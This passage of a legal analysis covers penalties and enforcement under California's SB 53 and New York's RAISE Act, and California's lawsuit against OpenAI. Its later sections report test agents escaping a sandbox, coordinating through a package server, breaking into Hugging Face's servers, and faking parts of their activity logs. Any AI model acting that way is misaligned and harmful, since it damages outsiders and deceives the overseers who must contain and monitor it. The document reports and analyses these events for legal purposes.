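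An attorney general suing an AI developer would have the same problem proving what was said aloud. If executives reassured customers in dozens of private briefings, the state would need recordings, slides or witnesses to show what they told each audience. This problem doesn't arise with a published framework or system card, because its wording is fixed.

Johnson & Johnson paid about 44 times as much as Overstock, although both companies misled large numbers of people and were penalized under the same two laws. The gap reflects how serious each deception was, as well as what each court counted as a violation. The trial court in the mesh case found that concealment had "real consequences for real people", including patients left with permanent injuries, while the *Overstock* judge rated the retailer's misconduct as moderately serious. Judges seem to consider what total penalty would be sensible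 when they choose what to count. A court is therefore likely to count violations less favorably for a developer that concealed a dangerous failure than for one that filed a harmless report late.

### First and later violations in New York

New York's courts have not yet interpreted the RAISE Act, and California's rulings do not bind them. A New York judge could still find those rulings persuasive because the two acts' penalty clauses match closely. New York's general consumer-protection law offers little extra guidance, since it allows up to $5,000 per violation without defining "violation."

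The RAISE Act also leaves unclear when a violation counts as "subsequent", a problem that SB 53 avoids. On one reading, the $3 million ceiling applies to any violation after the first, even if the attorney general proves both in the same lawsuit. On another, it applies only after a court has found a first violation, so that the company has had a warning. The text favours the first reading, because it does not mention an earlier judgment or finding. The second better explains why repeat offenders face a higher penalty, and a company would add that courts often interpret penal provisions narrowly.

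It is also unclear how to classify violations that happen at the same time. If a developer publishes a framework, a transparency report and a blog post on the same morning and all three are unlawful, none is obviously "subsequent" to the others. The ceiling would be $3 million if all three counted as first violations and $7 million if two counted as subsequent.

### A worked example

If a developer fails to send 80 separate reports and a court counts each failure as one violation, the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $80 million. Under the RAISE Act it is $238 million, with $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other 79. The RAISE Act maximum also falls to $80 million if the stricter reading of "subsequent" prevails and no court has yet found a violation.

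Now suppose that California sues two affiliated companies under the UCL, alleging that each committed all 80 violations as unlawful business practices. The ceiling is 80 × $2,500 × 2, or $400,000. The table shows how the three ceilings change if the court treats the failures as one continuing violation, or if every report is 30 days late and the court counts each day.

| How the court counts | SB 53, one developer | RAISE Act, one developer | UCL, two defendants |
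|---|---|---|---|
| 80 violations | $80 million | $238 million | $400,000 |
| One continuing violation | $1 million | $1 million | $5,000 |
| 80 failures × 30 days | $2.4 billion | $7.198 billion | $12 million |

The figure of 80 violations is used for convenience, and a developer is unlikely to commit that many. The definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow that a developer would probably not have 80 to report, and developers must file only about four internal-use summaries a year. A bad year might include three missing transparency reports, four missing summaries and one unreported incident. The maximum penalty for those eight violations would be $8 million in California and $22 million in New York.

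When a company misleads the public, the UCL ceiling can exceed SB 53's. Suppose a developer falsely announces that a model passed its safety tests, and one million Californians read the announcement. If a court follows *Jayhill* and counts each reader as a violation, the UCL ceiling is $2.5 billion for one defendant and $5 billion for two. At the $1,250 rate from the mesh case, two defendants would still owe $2.5 billion. Under SB 53, the announcement is one false statement, with a ceiling of $1 million. A single defendant that misled 32,000 people would face up to $80 million under the UCL, the same as SB 53's ceiling for 80 reporting failures.

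A $5 billion judgment is unlikely, because the judge in *Overstock* refused to count viewers for much the same reason. The figure is more useful to an attorney general in negotiation, where a company has to consider the worst outcome. It also means that a company that lies to a large audience could owe more under the UCL than under SB 53, even though the UCL's cap per violation is one four-hundredth of SB 53's.

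### How the largest technology recoveries reached their size

States have already obtained far more from technology companies than the $80 million in the example. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over its use of facial recognition, and Google agreed in 2025 to pay the state $1.375 billion over location tracking, private browsing and biometric data. Google had settled with 40 states over location tracking in 2022, for $391.5 million. In 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that it had misled the public about the safety of young users. (California's own privacy settlements have been much smaller.)

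The table divides each amount by a statutory ceiling to find the smallest number of violations that could justify it.

| Recovery | Amount | Ceiling per violation | Violations needed at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Meta, 2024 | $1.4 billion | $25,000 (biometric privacy law) | 56,000 |
| Texas and Google, 2025 | $1.375 billion | $25,000 (biometric claims only) | 55,000 |
| 40 states and Google, 2022 | $391.5 million | Varies by state | 78,300 at $5,000 each |
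| New Mexico and Meta, 2026 | $375 million | $5,000 | 75,000 |

These counts are small compared with the number of people involved. Texas has about 30 million residents. If Meta had unlawfully scanned the faces of only one million of them, the maximum penalty would have been $25 billion, and the settlement was under 6% of that. Texas and Meta negotiated a total with the theoretical maximum in mind, and they didn't have to agree on how many violations took place. New Mexico's figure is firmer evidence of how penalties add up, because jurors imposed it after a trial.

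No single maximum applied to the 40-state settlement because each state relied on its own consumer law. An equal division would have given each state a little under $10 million, about the maximum penalty for ten violations of SB 53.

The large totals were possible because the companies had dealt with enormous numbers of people, and each person could count as a separate violation. Most duties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act aren't counted per person. A developer owes an incident report to one state agency, so failing to send it is one violation, however many people the incident endangered. The danger affects the severity of the violation, and therefore the size of the penalty under the cap, but not the number of violations.

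SB 53 does not set penalties per affected person, though California legislators can write such penalties when they want to. *Civil Code section 1798.503*, which governs how operating systems and app stores signal users' ages, sets penalties of up to $2,500 "per affected child" for negligent violations and $7,500 for intentional ones.

The state has its best chance of counting violations per person under the ban on false statements, because the public reads those statements and the court in *Jayhill* counted listeners. But the same court refused to believe that legislators wanted a $62,500 penalty for misleading one person. Counting readers under SB 53 would allow a penalty of up to $1 million for each reader, or $1 billion for a blog post with 1,000 readers, so a court is much more likely to count the post as one violation.

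Under the AI laws, the number of violations can grow with the developer's own activity. A company that releases a dozen new models in a year must publish a dozen transparency reports, and a company with a long, specific framework has more commitments to break. Unless a court counts each day as a separate violation, the maximum penalty in a serious case would probably be in the millions or low tens of millions of dollars. An attorney general who wants more will have to add claims under general consumer law.

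### The constitutional limit

A correctly counted penalty can still be unconstitutionally large. The Eighth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution and California's constitution both ban excessive fines. In *Overstock*, the California Court of Appeal asked whether the penalty was grossly disproportionate to the offence, considering how blameworthy the defendant was, how the penalty compared with the harm, what similar statutes allow, and whether the defendant could pay. Appeal judges accept the trial court's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, but decide for themselves whether the fine is excessive. Overstock lost on this point too, because its practices were persistent and willful, the penalty was far below the statutory maximum, and the company could afford it.

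An AI developer would have a stronger argument if it were penalized for an honest mistake that hurt nobody, because it could point to its limited blame and the lack of harm. It could also compare SB 53 with the carbon-offset law, which caps the total penalty for missing disclosures at $500,000. The state would answer that the comparison is poor because SB 53's disclosures concern events that could kill more than 50 people.

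Ability to pay depends on the developer. For a developer with annual revenue just above $500 million, the $80 million in the worked example is 16% of that revenue and the $238 million is nearly half. The richest developers could pay either sum, so they would have to rely on the other three factors.

The constitutional objection is most serious where penalties accumulate daily without a cap. In *Hale v. Morgan* (1978), the California Supreme Court found mandatory, potentially limitless penalties excessive on the facts of a landlord-tenant dispute. SB 53 does not have the same defect because it lets judges set a low amount for each violation, but a judge who counted each day as a separate violation would need to set a low amount to keep the total from becoming excessive.

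Overstock also argued that prosecutors had waited for years while the daily penalties mounted. The court held that the company had raised this argument too late and that it had no merit anyway, because Overstock had known about the investigation since 2007 and continued its conduct. The argument would be stronger for a company that first learned of an alleged violation from the complaint, and stronger still if the attorney general had deliberately delayed to increase the penalty.

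New York's most prominent recent ruling on excessive fines came in *People v. Trump*. Attorney General Letitia James sued Donald Trump, his company and several executives for inflating the value of their assets in statements to banks and insurers. In February 2024, a trial judge ordered the defendants to give up about $364 million in gains, plus interest. The total had passed $500 million by August 2025, when the Appellate Division, a mid-level state appeals court, threw out the payment as an excessive fine but kept restrictions on the defendants' business activities. The five judges disagreed about whether James had proved her case. Two who believed she had proved it also wrote that the harm did not justify an award of nearly half a billion dollars to the state. James then appealed to the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court.

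That award was based on the defendants' gains and had no statutory cap. RAISE Act penalties are capped, and a court is likely to give some weight to the legislature's judgment that a single violation can merit $1 million or $3 million. But in both kinds of case, the money goes to the state, and the attorney general can win without showing that anyone suffered a loss. A developer facing $238 million for 80 missing reports that hurt nobody would rely heavily on the Appellate Division's reasoning, though that reasoning would be of little use to a developer facing $4 million for two serious breaches.

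## Why private parties cannot sue, and the exceptions

Only public officials can collect the penalties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Lawyers call this exclusive public enforcement, meaning that a customer or advocacy group that catches a company violating the statute cannot sue under it. A statute that lets them sue gives them a private right of action.

The California Legislature allowed recovery of SB 53's penalty "in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General", but did not mention private suits for anything other than the penalty. New York's legislators addressed private suits directly, providing that nothing in the RAISE Act may be construed to "establish, authorize or create a private right of action" (New York State Senate, *Section 1427 Violations*, 2026).

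Both acts also have a savings clause, which keeps other law in force. The New York State Senate's *Section 1424 Duties and obligations* (2026) preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law", and California's clause uses the same phrase. People who can already sue a developer under another law therefore keep that right, even if the same conduct also breaks SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

### The arguments over exclusive enforcement

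One argument for a single enforcer is consistency. If anyone could sue, many judges might have to interpret "materially" misleading before any public official had formed a view. But judges decide what a statute means whoever brings the case, and appeal courts can settle conflicting rulings. A single enforcer that rarely sues could also leave the term undefined for years.

Businesses also fear speculative lawsuits, which California has seen before. In 1979 the state's highest court let injured people use a statute on unfair insurance practices to sue the insurers of those who had harmed them. It overruled that decision in *Moradi-Shalal* (1988), partly because litigation had multiplied and insurance costs had risen. The comparison with AI is loose, since insurers handle huge numbers of claims and only a few companies owe duties under SB 53. Still, if private lawyers could collect up to $1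 million per violation, they would have good reason to search every system card for mistakes. Legislators could have removed most of that incentive by letting private parties sue for court orders but not for money.

The best argument for letting only the attorneys general sue is that private lawsuits could expose dangerous information. Each side in a lawsuit can demand the other's documents, and a plaintiff would want the results of biological-weapons tests or an account of how a model got past its controls. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests, but not from demands made in litigation. Judges can reduce the risk by sealing documents and restricting them to the lawyers and experts in a case, but every additional case gives more people access.

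The objection to exclusive enforcement is that the attorney general can end a matter by not acting on it. The Midas Project could publicly accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex, but it could not sue under SB 53 to have a judge decide who was right. Defenders can reply that voters choose the attorney general, and that SB 53 lets the attorney general and Cal OES pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. Neither safeguard helps much if the breach never becomes public, because voters cannot punish an attorney general for ignoring a report they have not seen.

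### Employees who report dangers

California's legislators created one private right to sue, for whistleblowers. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* says this right includes fee-shifting, so a company that loses may have to pay the employee's lawyers.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. The protection also covers reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe either claim, so a report that turns out to be wrong can still be protected.

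If a developer dismisses a safety researcher a week after such a report, the researcher must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway for legitimate reasons. Meanwhile, the judge can issue a temporary order if the researcher shows reasonable cause, and must consider whether the dismissal would make colleagues afraid to speak up. The developer cannot suspend the order by appealing.

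The whistleblower section mentions only injunctions and legal fees as relief, but it makes its remedies "cumulative" with those under other state laws. The researcher could therefore add a claim for lost pay under general employment law. Employees outside safety roles can still use California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves intact.

Employees can bring these suits against companies that the attorney general cannot penalize under SB 53, since the ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. But the suits concern how the company treated an employee, so a researcher could win without the court deciding whether the developer broke its framework.

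The final RAISE Act has no equivalent whistleblower provision. None of the ten sections in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly version of the March 2026 amendments, deals with whistleblowers. Employees in New York have to rely on the state's general employment law.

### Borrowing another statute

California's UCL offers private plaintiffs a less direct route. It bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and courts read "unlawful" to include a breach of almost any other law. A plaintiff can therefore "borrow" the other law by proving that the company broke it and then seeking the UCL's own remedies. A private plaintiff can get an injunction and restitution, which is the return of money the company took from the plaintiff, but not damages or civil penalties.

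In *Stop Youth Addiction, Inc. v. Lucky Stores, Inc.* (1998), the California Supreme Court allowed a private plaintiff to base its suit on a statute that only public officials can enforce. A for-profit corporation sued a retailer for selling cigarettes to children and asked for $10 billion in restitution to the state. The Penal Code section on such sales provided for criminal prosecution or a civil suit by a city attorney, county counsel or district attorney, and gave private parties no role. The retailer argued that these were the only ways to enforce the section.

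The court disagreed for two reasons. First, the corporation's right to sue came from the UCL itself, so it did not matter that the tobacco law gave it none. Second, UCL remedies add to those in other laws "unless otherwise expressly provided", and neither of the state's two tobacco statutes expressly did so. The court contrasted them with a law on price labels, whose remedies are "the exclusive remedies available to any person, state or local agency".

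In *Zhang v. Super. Ct* (2013), the California Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs could not borrow the insurance-practices statute from *Moradi-Shalal*, because legislators had meant only the Insurance Commissioner to enforce it. Yanting Zhang, whose commercial property had been damaged by fire, alleged that an insurer had advertised prompt and proper payment of claims while intending to underpay them. Although this conduct arguably broke the insurance-practices statute, Zhang could still bring a UCL claim because false advertising and bad-faith handling of a claim were also wrongful under other law.

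The cases leave some doubt about how clear a bar has to be. The UCL Practitioner's *Supreme Court reconfirms broad scope of UCL's unlawful prong* (2013) quotes the test from *Rose v. Bank of America*, decided on the same day as *Zhang*: another provision must actually "bar" the action or clearly permit the conduct. That test sounds strict, but the court in *Zhang* found its bar partly in the insurance statute's history, even though the statute had no clause forbidding UCL suits. Justice Kathryn Werdegar, who had written *Stop Youth Addiction*, agreed that Zhang could sue but thought that private plaintiffs should be able to borrow the insurance statute too. The law firm Seyfarth reads the 2013 cases as blocking "unlawful" claims whenever legislators specifically intended to rule out private enforcement.

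### Could a private plaintiff borrow SB 53?

A developer would argue first from the word "only" in SB 53. Legislators considered who should enforce the law and named one official, which looks like the kind of choice that the court respected in *Zhang*. Allowing private suits over missing reports and breaches of frameworks would create the many enforcers that the legislature had avoided.

The plaintiff has the better argument from the text. "Only" applies to the civil penalty, which a private UCL plaintiff cannot seek anyway. The tobacco law also named its enforcers, and that did not prevent borrowing. SB 53's savings clause preserves existing remedies, which included those under the UCL when legislators passed the act in 2025. Legislators had known since 1998 that a bar on UCL remedies should be express, and they did not write one. No court has decided the question, but one that follows *Stop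 Youth Addiction* would probably allow borrowing, while one that gives more weight to legislative purpose could refuse.

Even if borrowing is allowed, few people could use it. The corporation in the tobacco case could sue without having lost anything, but in 2004 voters passed Proposition 64, which limits private UCL suits to plaintiffs who have "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice. Plaintiffs who want to represent others must also bring a class action.

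Consider three possible plaintiffs:

- A subscriber who paid for an AI service because the developer falsely announced that it had passed its safety tests has lost money, and could ask for the subscription fees back.
- A company that spent money repairing its systems after a model attacked them has also lost money. It could seek an injunction if a broken framework commitment caused the attack. It could not recover its repair costs as restitution, because the developer never received that money.
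- A member of the public who discovers that a developer failed to send Cal OES a quarterly summary has lost nothing and cannot sue.

The subscriber does not need SB 53, because a false safety claim can itself be a "fraudulent" practice, as false advertising was in *Zhang*. The California Supreme Court's *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002) arose from a similar complaint, a private suit accusing Nike of making false statements about its labor practices to sell its products. Borrowing from SB 53 would matter most for missing documents and unreported incidents, where a private plaintiff is least likely to have lost money.

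Nonprofits are now testing how far a private UCL suit can go. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two others sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX AI companies in San Francisco on 12 November (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite the Hugging Face attack and other cases in which AI agents acted without human control, and that they want the court to halt further development.

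The groups will have to show that they lost money or property themselves, which is possible for an advocacy organization. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted that staff time diverted to counter an unlawful practice could count, provided the organization did not spend it on the lawsuit. An order halting development would be much harder to win. It would go far beyond anything SB 53 requires, and judges have broad discretion over UCL injunctions and must weigh fairness to both sides.

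### District and city attorneys

Local prosecutors have a stronger position than private plaintiffs because they do not have to show that they lost money and can seek the UCL's civil penalties. Under the UCL, district attorneys can sue in the name of the people of California, and so can the city attorneys of the largest cities, including San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered. A district attorney could therefore sue over the missing quarterly summary, even though no private person could.

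District attorneys still could not seek SB 53's own penalty, but it is unsettled whether the word "only" also prevents them from basing an unfair competition claim on a breach of the act. A developer could argue that "only" means little if each of California's 58 district attorneys can seek penalties for the same breach, even under another law. A prosecutor could answer with *People v. McKale* (1979), in which the California Supreme Court held that "a parallel action for unfair competition is proper" even where a statute has its own enforcement scheme. The bar in *Zhang* also concerned private suits, so it is weaker authority against a public official.

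SB 53 overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and a company might argue that this shows legislators wanted local governments excluded from enforcement. The retailer in *Stop Youth Addiction* made a similar argument from a clause restricting local tobacco ordinances. The court rejected it because a UCL suit applies state law and is not local regulation. By the same reasoning, San Francisco's city attorney could probably sue a developer for violating SB 53, even though the city could not pass its own frontier AI ordinance.

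New York's act gives private plaintiffs no comparable way to sue. The state's general business-practices law does not ban "unlawful" practices, so a plaintiff cannot use it to sue over a RAISE Act violation alone. Legislators also agreed in 2026 to clarify that the business-practices law's private right of action covers only deceptive conduct (Cubita and Turetsky, 2026, *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment*). A New York customer misled about a model's safety might have a claim under that law, but one who merely discovers that a report was late would not.

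### Frameworks as evidence in other lawsuits

Private plaintiffs already sue AI developers under other laws. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyses five new private complaints against the company in October. Plaintiffs in such cases could use a developer's published framework as evidence without suing under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

In a negligence case, an injured person has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. The developer's own framework can help prove the failure. If the framework said that models at a certain level could carry out cyberattacks, the developer will struggle to claim that an attack by such a model was unforeseeable. If it also named a safeguard that the developer then skipped, the plaintiff has evidence that the precaution was practical. The developer can respond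 that it promised more than reasonable care requires, and courts commonly treat internal rules as evidence of what was reasonable but not as the legal standard. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the missing safeguard would have prevented the harm.

Shareholders could sue under securities law, claiming they were misled, if a company assured investors that it followed its framework and its share price fell when they learned otherwise. The AI acts' exclusion of share-price losses applies only within those acts, so it does not block a securities claim. In a federal fraud case, investors would also have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. The attorney general need not prove this to penalize a company for violating its framework.

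## California's lawsuit against OpenAI under general law

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI because AI agents it was testing had broken into another company's computers. (An agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task with little human direction.) SB 53 had been in force for more than ten months, but the caption of Bonta's complaint cites two much older laws, the UCL and public nuisance law. Public nuisance law lets officials stop conduct that harms a whole community.

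### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to see the most the models could do. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, but the sandbox was connected to Artifactory, a program that fetched software packages from outside.

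According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent first reached the internet through Artifactory on 26 May, during training, and agents also used it as a message board to communicate with one another. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. The leaders who handled an Artifactory outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand what the messages meant. OpenAI rebuilt the system by 8 July and resumed testing, and agents regained internet access the same day.

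On 10 July an agent shared 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. Over the next two days, agents searching for ExploitGym solutions exploited previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, then spread across several groups of machines. Most already had the right answer, but they had read in public code that the grader also checked how a model found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check that, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

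Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without saying who was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI traced it to its own test, and it announced its involvement the next day (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face stated that agents had accessed five customer datasets.

The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent report in late August. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents had found the message board and 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI restricted the researchers to events between 26 June and 13 July. They also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded, and the state's case depends heavily on both questions.

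### From disclosure to complaint

Bonta already had some authority over OpenAI's safety practices. In 2025 he approved the company's restructuring under a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico. By early September he had opened an investigation into the attack. His office served a subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later, 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure. By then, the office and OpenAI were disputing how fully the company had answered the office's subpoenas.

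In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. He alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and was foreseeable from earlier signs of escape, which OpenAI had ignored or missed. He also alleges attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases of health information. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

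California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made only 27 of those incidents public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Neither number shows how serious the incidents were. The gap helps the state most if OpenAI's public statements gave the impression that it had disclosed everything. In an update on 28 July, for example, OpenAI wrote that it was finding "a small number of cases" in which models had used exposed credentials on other services. Bonta could contrast that phrase with the more than 80 incidents. OpenAI could reply that it was describing one type of incident, in a review it had not finished.

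The parties also give different accounts of how OpenAI discovered the attack. According to Bonta, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI wrote in August that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that it then notified Hugging Face. Server logs and messages should settle this, but the state can make its main point on either account, because agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. Even on OpenAI's account, its monitoring took eight days to raise the alert.

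OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded publicly by describing an "extensive and transparent effort" to address misaligned activity by OpenAI's models. He said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Similar failures at other labs don't legally excuse OpenAI's conduct, but they could help it argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. As of early December, news coverage had reported no court response from OpenAI. California defendants ordinarily have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so none was due before the middle of the month.

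### The unfair competition claim

To win under the UCL, the state must prove that OpenAI committed an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice. OpenAI may object that testing an unreleased model internally is research, not a business practice, but courts read that term broadly, and OpenAI develops models to sell access to them.

A practice is "fraudulent" under the UCL if it is likely to deceive members of the public. Bonta must identify particular statements and show that they were misleading, but he does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a customer relied on what it said. The complaint refers to assurances of robust monitoring and of sandboxes secure enough to prevent models from breaking out. If OpenAI made those assurances after its own staff had seen agents reach the internet in late May, the state has a strong claim. OpenAI's best defense is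 probably that it disclosed the weaknesses elsewhere, as it did for its after-the-fact monitoring in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. But that disclosure would also show that OpenAI knew about the limitation five months before the attack.

Courts have not settled on one test for an "unfair" practice in consumer cases. Some weigh the practice's harm against its usefulness. Others ask whether the practice violates a public policy found in a specific law. Under that test, the state could point to the policies in SB 53 without proving a breach of the act.

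To prove an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), the state would have to show that OpenAI violated another law. LawAI, a legal research institute, expects California to use the UCL this way to enforce its AI training-data disclosure law, which has no enforcement clause. Federal computer-crime law would be difficult to use against OpenAI because it requires intent, and no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face, as a legal commentary on Mondaq points out.

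SB 53 is another law that the state could borrow. The complaint's caption and opening paragraphs don't mention it, but that alone doesn't exclude it, because a caption identifies the law a plaintiff is suing under and need not list every law the plaintiff borrows. The allegations quoted by The Straits Times, of "deficient safety procedures" and misleading statements, can support claims of unfairness and deception without SB 53. If the state did borrow SB 53, the UCL's cap per violation would apply, which is much lower than SB 53's. The word "only" in SB 53's penalty clause would not prevent the borrowing, since the plaintiff is the attorney general.

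### The public nuisance claim

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance as something that harms health, offends the senses or obstructs the free use of property, and so interferes with people's enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a community or a considerable number of people at the same time. The state must show that OpenAI created or contributed to such a condition, that the interference was substantial and unreasonable, and that OpenAI's conduct caused it.

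Nuisance law developed around problems like smoke, blocked roads and polluted water. Its use against AI developers is new, although Florida also included a nuisance claim when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). Earlier cases about other industries suggest where California's claim is strong and where it is weak.

The state's best precedent is *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017). The California Court of Appeal held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies argued that paint in private houses did not interfere with any public right. The court disagreed, comparing housing to water and electricity as a resource a community needs. Attorney General Bonta could make the same argument about computer networks. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he objected to making the public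 bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

OpenAI can reply that lead paint was in a vast number of homes, whereas the July attack mainly affected one company and five customer datasets. I think the success of this objection will depend on how serious the other incidents were. If they were trivial, the state has one victim and a general fear that there will be more.

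 If they were serious, it can describe a danger to anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

In *In re Firearm Cases* (2005), the California Court of Appeal ruled against local governments that had sued gun companies for nuisance, because the governments had no evidence connecting the companies' sales practices to criminals' acquisition of guns. California has a much shorter causal chain to prove against OpenAI, whose own records trace the agents' steps from its test to Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could still blame the previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and in Hugging Face's software, but it was testing the models' ability to find flaws of that kind.

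Courts in other states have been less receptive to modern nuisance claims. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company no longer controlled the drugs after selling them. That ruling doesn't bind California's courts, and its reasoning about control is of little help to OpenAI because OpenAI was running the agents on its own systems.

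The state may have more trouble showing that a nuisance still exists. The attack is over, and OpenAI has deactivated the research model that drove most of it. Judges are reluctant to issue orders against harms that are only feared. Bonta therefore describes the danger as OpenAI's continuing practice of testing powerful models without adequate controls. His argument gained some support in August, when Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some internal work on a newer model, Astra, after finding that it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The pause also helps OpenAI, since it suggests that the company now acts on such findings.

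A court would also weigh the harm against the social value of the conduct. Developers need to test a model's hacking ability to know which safeguards it requires, and SB 53 itself requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks. The state can answer that it objects to poor containment, not testing. OpenAI might then argue that legislators chose transparency over detailed safety rules and that a judge should not write those rules through a nuisance order, though SB 53's savings clause weakens this argument.

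### What California wants from the court

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and abate the nuisance, which means removing the danger. He also seeks up to $2,500 for each UCL violation by each of the two defendants, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. The other monetary claims are for restitution and the surrender of profits from the alleged violations.

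Profits will be hard to calculate because OpenAI never sold the research model behind most of the attack. The state would have to connect OpenAI's misleading statements to sales of other products, or show how much money OpenAI saved by neglecting safeguards.

The court-ordered changes could matter more than the money. OpenAI has already promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. It can abandon these voluntary promises, but it would risk punishment for contempt if it disobeyed a court order. To get an order under the UCL, the state will have to show that the misconduct is continuing or likely to recur, and OpenAI will cite the same improvements as evidence that it is neither.

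Abatement can also be expensive. In the lead-paint case, the trial judge ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to remove the hazard. The Court of Appeal limited the order to homes built before 1951, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Bonta would need to identify comparable clean-up work before a court would order OpenAI to pay for it.

### Whether SB 53 required a report

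California's emergency agency, Cal OES, concluded that the attack did not require a report under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the agency, testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require injury, death or catastrophic harm, which nobody has alleged.

The last of the four kinds is deception of the developer. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) found every element of this kind uncertain. The first element is deception. When the paper was written in July, it was unclear whether the agents had hidden what they were doing or had simply used every available means to complete the task. The case for deception has since been strengthened by the METR report, which found that agents had faked parts of their own activity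 logs. Snow testified more than two weeks before that report came out.

The behaviour must also occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion is narrower than the one described in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which says SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test that OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking within a sandbox, not to see whether models would deceive the company or attack an outsider, and Arnold and Llerena think this element is arguably met.

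The hardest element to prove is that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena argue that an attack with little financial damage and no injuries falls far short of the mass harm the statute addresses. However, hundreds of agents coordinated a cyberattack without human direction and evaded their developer's control, and SB 53 lists both kinds of conduct in its definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". The state therefore has a reasonable argument that the attack was reportable, but it could easily lose. Cal OES's view would not bind a court, though OpenAI would certainly cite it.

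Even a successful claim might produce only a small penalty. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due on 4 August. By then it had told the public about the attack, so failing to report it to Cal OES would have concealed little. The earlier escapes could matter more. If what staff saw in late May already met the definition, a report would have been due by mid-June, about a month before the attack, and could have warned the state.

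### Why Bonta may have chosen general law

Bonta's published statement about the lawsuit does not explain why he sued under general law rather than SB 53, so any account of his reasons is partly inference. Cal OES's position, which is on record, would have made a claim over an unreported incident awkward because one state office would have been contradicting another. But that explains only why he did not bring that type of SB 53 claim. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies, and either allegation might have supported a claim under the act.

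Those two claims would probably have been harder to prove than the UCL claim. An internal policy is not necessarily part of the framework that OpenAI published under SB 53. The act's ban on false statements covers only certain subjects and has a good-faith exception. Under the UCL, by contrast, the state can challenge a misleading claim about ordinary cybersecurity, and good faith is not a defence to liability.

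The available remedies are another likely reason Bonta sued under general law. The law firm O'Melveny says violating SB 53 leads to civil penalties, and the law's penalty clause does not mention injunctions. A court might decide it can issue them anyway, but the UCL and nuisance law explicitly provide for them. This difference plausibly influenced Bonta, since he is asking for changes to how OpenAI tests its models, but that is an inference.

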